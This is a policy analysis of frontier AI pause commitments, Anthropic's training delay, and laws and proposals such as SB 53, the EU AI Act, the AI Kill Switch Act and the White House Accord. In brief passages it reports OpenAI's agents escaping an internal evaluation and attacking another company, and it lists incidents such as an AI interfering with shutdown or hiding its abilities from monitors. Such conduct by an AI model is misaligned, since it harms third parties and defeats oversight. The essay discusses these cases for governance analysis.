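The delay also seems to go beyond what Anthropic's policy still requires, since its promises apply only if the company has a clear lead or if every comparable rival has contained the risk. Amodei described a race in which American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and he did not suggest that all of Anthropic's rivals had their risks under control.

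Outsiders have limited means of confirming the delay. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. They are probably the people best placed to notice a large training run starting early, but they could only report it, not prevent it. Amodei's passage about the delay does not name anyone who will confirm it. Outsiders would also struggle to establish that pre-training would otherwise have begun in November, because Anthropic set the schedule.

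Anthropic also introduced a rule that after training a future model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the waiting period could grow. An evaluator could check this rule more easily than most pause commitments, since it applies whether or not a test finds danger and depends largely on two dates. But Anthropic calls the rule experimental and decides which models advance the frontier. Two weeks is also a short time to find a fault that went unnoticed during months of training.

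### Companies that are willing to stop and companies that are not

In its July index, the Future of Life Institute noted that the leading companies' calls for a pause all depended on companies in several countries stopping together, and that none had promised to go first. Within weeks, OpenAI stopped part of its training on its own. So a company will sometimes halt work without a regulator's order, even while its rivals continue.

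But the halts were short and partial. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because rivals are so close, which is also a reason to doubt that a company would stop for much longer. Nothing either company did in 2026 tests whether it would accept a pause of several years, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy might have required. Amodei wrote in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

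Most of the halts also followed events that would have embarrassed any company. OpenAI's agents had attacked another business, and continuing unchanged would have exposed OpenAI to more incidents and blame. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on slowing AI development, for the summer pauses. The pseudonymous commentator Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, replied, "Next time let's do it proactively". Anthropic's November delay is the stronger case because, by its own account, nothing had gone wrong. Eleven days before announcing it, the company completed the largest stock market debut on record, as Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A delay could cost its new shareholders money, but it could also reassure customers and lawmakers, and it is unclear from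 the public record how much either mattered.

OpenAI and Anthropic were also the two highest-graded companies in the July index, so their pauses are weak evidence of what other companies would do. Axios reported in August that every major AI lab had disclosed recent cyber incidents, which suggests the problem was wider than these two companies. The index's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, and that DeepSeek had not published a framework and left the most extreme risks to government guidance. A pause at OpenAI or Anthropic does not oblige xAI or DeepSeek to slow down, and may give them time to catch up. Amodei now wants legislation that would block any company from training models past certain thresholds without matching safeguards.

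## Have the policies led to binding rules, and can a regulator now halt training?

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the companies' safety frameworks into legal duties, much as Christiano and METR hoped in 2023. None of these laws explicitly gives a regulator the power to stop a training run. A company that breaks its own framework may now have to pay a fine, and the EU can also take a model off the market.

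### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, tests models against them, chooses safeguards and protects unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from that use.

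The company must also follow the framework, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if it does not. But SB 53 sets no thresholds of its own and does not require a pause, so a company can comply with the law even if its framework never mentions stopping. The law also gives no state official the power to order a halt.

In 2024, California came closer to creating a power to halt training. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, even during training, and would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. SB 53 became law a year later without the shutdown requirement. That outcome fits both Christiano's forecast that the policies would lead to law and the fear that legislators would enact the companies' existing practices instead of something stricter.

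New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026 to resemble SB 53, does not bind anyone until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will then have to follow their own frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original text would have barred companies from releasing, though not from training, a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

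### The European Union

The EU's AI Act carries much larger penalties. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

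The Act brings in safety frameworks through the Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, commit to writing a framework, implementing it and giving the Commission's AI Office access to it. They also commit to developing a model further only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is a pause commitment, but each company chooses and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance by other means.

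Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, though it could help the Commission prove that a company had broken the Act. The fine for breaking the Act can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it. If the evaluation raises serious concern, it can require the company to reduce the risk and, where necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

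It is doubtful whether the Commission could stop a training run, because the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and restriction, withdrawal and recall are remedies for products. The Commission's lawyers might still argue that a halt is one way of reducing risk, and its guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the main pre-training run. The one indirect route is for a company to offer a pause itself. If a company offers measures against a systemic risk while the Commission is looking into that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

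### A legal duty to follow rules the company wrote

These laws can make it unlawful for a company to break its published framework, but the company still writes the framework and can revise it. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval.

A company can also choose which of its promises to place under SB 53. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained its general promise to pause, as a voluntary document. The law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic withdrew that promise, and it did not prevent the withdrawal.

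An early dispute over SB 53 shows how much depends on the wording of a company's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A company can defend its reading of an ambiguous sentence in its framework and later redraft that sentence, whereas it could not redraft a regulator's rule.

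Legal force may even discourage clear promises. The attorney general can enforce a company's promise to stop at a named test result, but has almost nothing to enforce if the company says only that it "may consider" stopping. Stelling and colleagues had already found mostly vague wording of this kind in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not create the habit, but it gives companies a reason to continue it.

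Still, legally requiring companies to follow their own frameworks puts some pressure on them. OpenAI was following its framework when it restricted work on Astra in August, and California law may well have required it to. A $1 million penalty would matter little to a company of that size, but a lawsuit would bring publicity and force it to disclose documents.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US government has already blocked access to frontier models, using a law designed for another purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models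 for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. They had restricted who could use the two models, and Anthropic could still train others.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a purpose-built alternative, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, but only if the company also offers the technology to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A well-funded laboratory with no product would therefore fall outside the bill, however capable its models. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the bill's definitions every year and could widen them to include such a laboratory.

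Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. Homeland Security could order these steps once it determined, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a system interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from monitors, or pursuing goals its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage.

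A company could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. It would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider the order, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

The bill does not mention training among the things that Homeland Security could stop. An order might still reach it in two ways. An order "may include" the listed steps, so the department could argue that halting training was also proportionate. And in reinforcement learning, a model has to run to produce the attempts that are scored, so an order to stop running it would interrupt that stage. Neither route clearly covers the pre-training of a new model, which has no users and has not caused an incident. The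 sponsors seem to have had released systems in mind. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the problem as one in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue or has insufficient guardrails".

The trigger also comes later than a pause commitment's, which depends on test results. Homeland Security could act only after something had gone wrong, and incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" would not count. That exception could exclude the case that prompted the bill, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The department could reply that the test stopped being controlled when the agents escaped, but a company would have grounds to dispute that.

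Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, called the bill "a great step" but said that the risk of human extinction needed further work. In 2024, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li criticized a similar shutdown requirement in SB 1047, arguing that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if somebody might later switch them off. Her objection has less force against a bill aimed at companies with $500 million in revenue. Still, no order to a developer can shut down copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

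The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general). The companies accepted four layers of oversight for their most advanced models, none of which lets the government stop a training run: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board supervision.

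The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies and a White House task force agreed that each company would set up an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for the controls and reviews by the boards are due in January.

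A company that misses a date faces no penalty. The administration could embarrass it or press for legislation, but the auditor could not stop its work. The pact is only "morally binding" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

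Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the layers of auditing as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Another advantage of the Accord is that it put six large American companies under the same commitments on the same day, which no company's own policy can do. It also set dates within ten weeks, while Congress was passing no legislation. The White House was considering whether to make it binding. If it does, the auditors may already know what to look for. METR wanted voluntary policies to provide this kind of practice.

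### A developer asks for binding rules

Amodei has asked for much more than the Accord. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) quotes his November essay, which proposed letting government block "internal frontier training" as well as releases when a model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. He wanted a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model, and outside evaluators would work within the companies.

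He also proposed capability thresholds. A public agency would block any model that reached a threshold without matching safety and security measures. This is METR's original scheme with a regulator in place of the company. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei preferred thresholds to a cap on computing because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh called the combination "something close to a license to train", since the agency could act even without an imminent danger.

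A separate speed limit would make a waiting period like Anthropic's compulsory for every frontier developer. The Straits Times reported that Amodei recommended a period of 60 to 90 days for this, four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. But the gap can also support Amodei's case for legislation because, as Stanton reported, he argues that a single company breaking ranks would be enough to endanger everyone.

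Anthropic would benefit from rules for all companies, because they would slow its rivals too. But some of Amodei's terms would be a burden on Anthropic. He opposes letting companies use compliance to shield themselves from lawsuits, and he wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with both positions, though he considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day calling for shared limits on AI's capabilities, but Parekh noted that they gave government no role in enforcing them.

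Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and say they will make AI legislation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expected President Trump to veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

### A promise and an order compared

A hypothetical example shows what difference an order would make. Developer A has just trained a model that reaches a dangerous threshold, and it needs six months to finish the safeguards. Rival B will reach the same threshold in three months and does not intend to stop. Both normally progress at the same speed, and A keeps working on its safeguards throughout.

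| Arrangement | What happens | Position after six months |
|---|---|---|
| A's promise, with a competitor clause | A pauses for three months, then resumes because B has caught up | Level; both have trained for three months past the threshold without finished safeguards |
| An order to A alone | A stops for six months and B passes it | B leads by three months, without safeguards |
| An order to all domestic firms to stop at the threshold | A stops at once, B three months later | Level at the threshold; each resumes when its safeguards are ready |
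| The same order, but B is abroad | A stops and B continues | B leads by three months, without safeguards |

The competitor clause cuts A's pause in half. Ordering only A to pause may leave the world no safer than A's promise did, because it gives the lead to B, the less careful company. The regulator's power helps most when it covers B. Even then, A loses its head start unless B is also slow to build safeguards or the regulator halts training at both companies on the same day.

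At the Kill Switch bill's maximum penalty, defying an order for six months would cost A about $3.6 billion, which might deter it. A single SB 53 penalty of $1 million would not deter A if a three-month lead was worth more than that. A also could not escape a regulator's order by editing its own framework, as a company can under SB 53. But neither SB 53 nor the bill would produce an order in this example. SB 53 gives no regulator the power to issue one, and the Kill Switch bill requires something to have gone wrong first, which has not happened here.

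Regulators have less power over foreign rivals. The EU can fine a foreign company that sells in Europe, but can do little about one that does not. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips and better protection against theft, so that Chinese developers fall further behind. In a companion post, Parekh reported Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A six-month halt could use up half or all of that lead, so the disadvantage of halting depends heavily on an estimate that nobody can make precisely.

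A regulator also needs to know that A has crossed the threshold. The regular summaries the state receives under SB 53 come from the company, and the Kill Switch bill would allow 15 days to report an incident. OpenAI restricted its own models immediately in July, before any official could have gathered the facts and consulted two other departments. Embedded evaluators could narrow this gap if they had a duty to report to the regulator and the regulator had staff who could understand them. Cohen similarly called for AI expertise that the companies do not own.

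A regulator can also be wrong. The June export controls cut off every user of two models, including Americans, whom they were never meant to affect. Under the Kill Switch bill, a company would have to obey a mistaken order while it appealed, and Homeland Security could reject its first request by not replying. However, if companies could ignore orders during an appeal, a training run might finish before the court ruled. A quick independent review and an expiry date on any emergency order would reduce both risks, but the bill provides neither.
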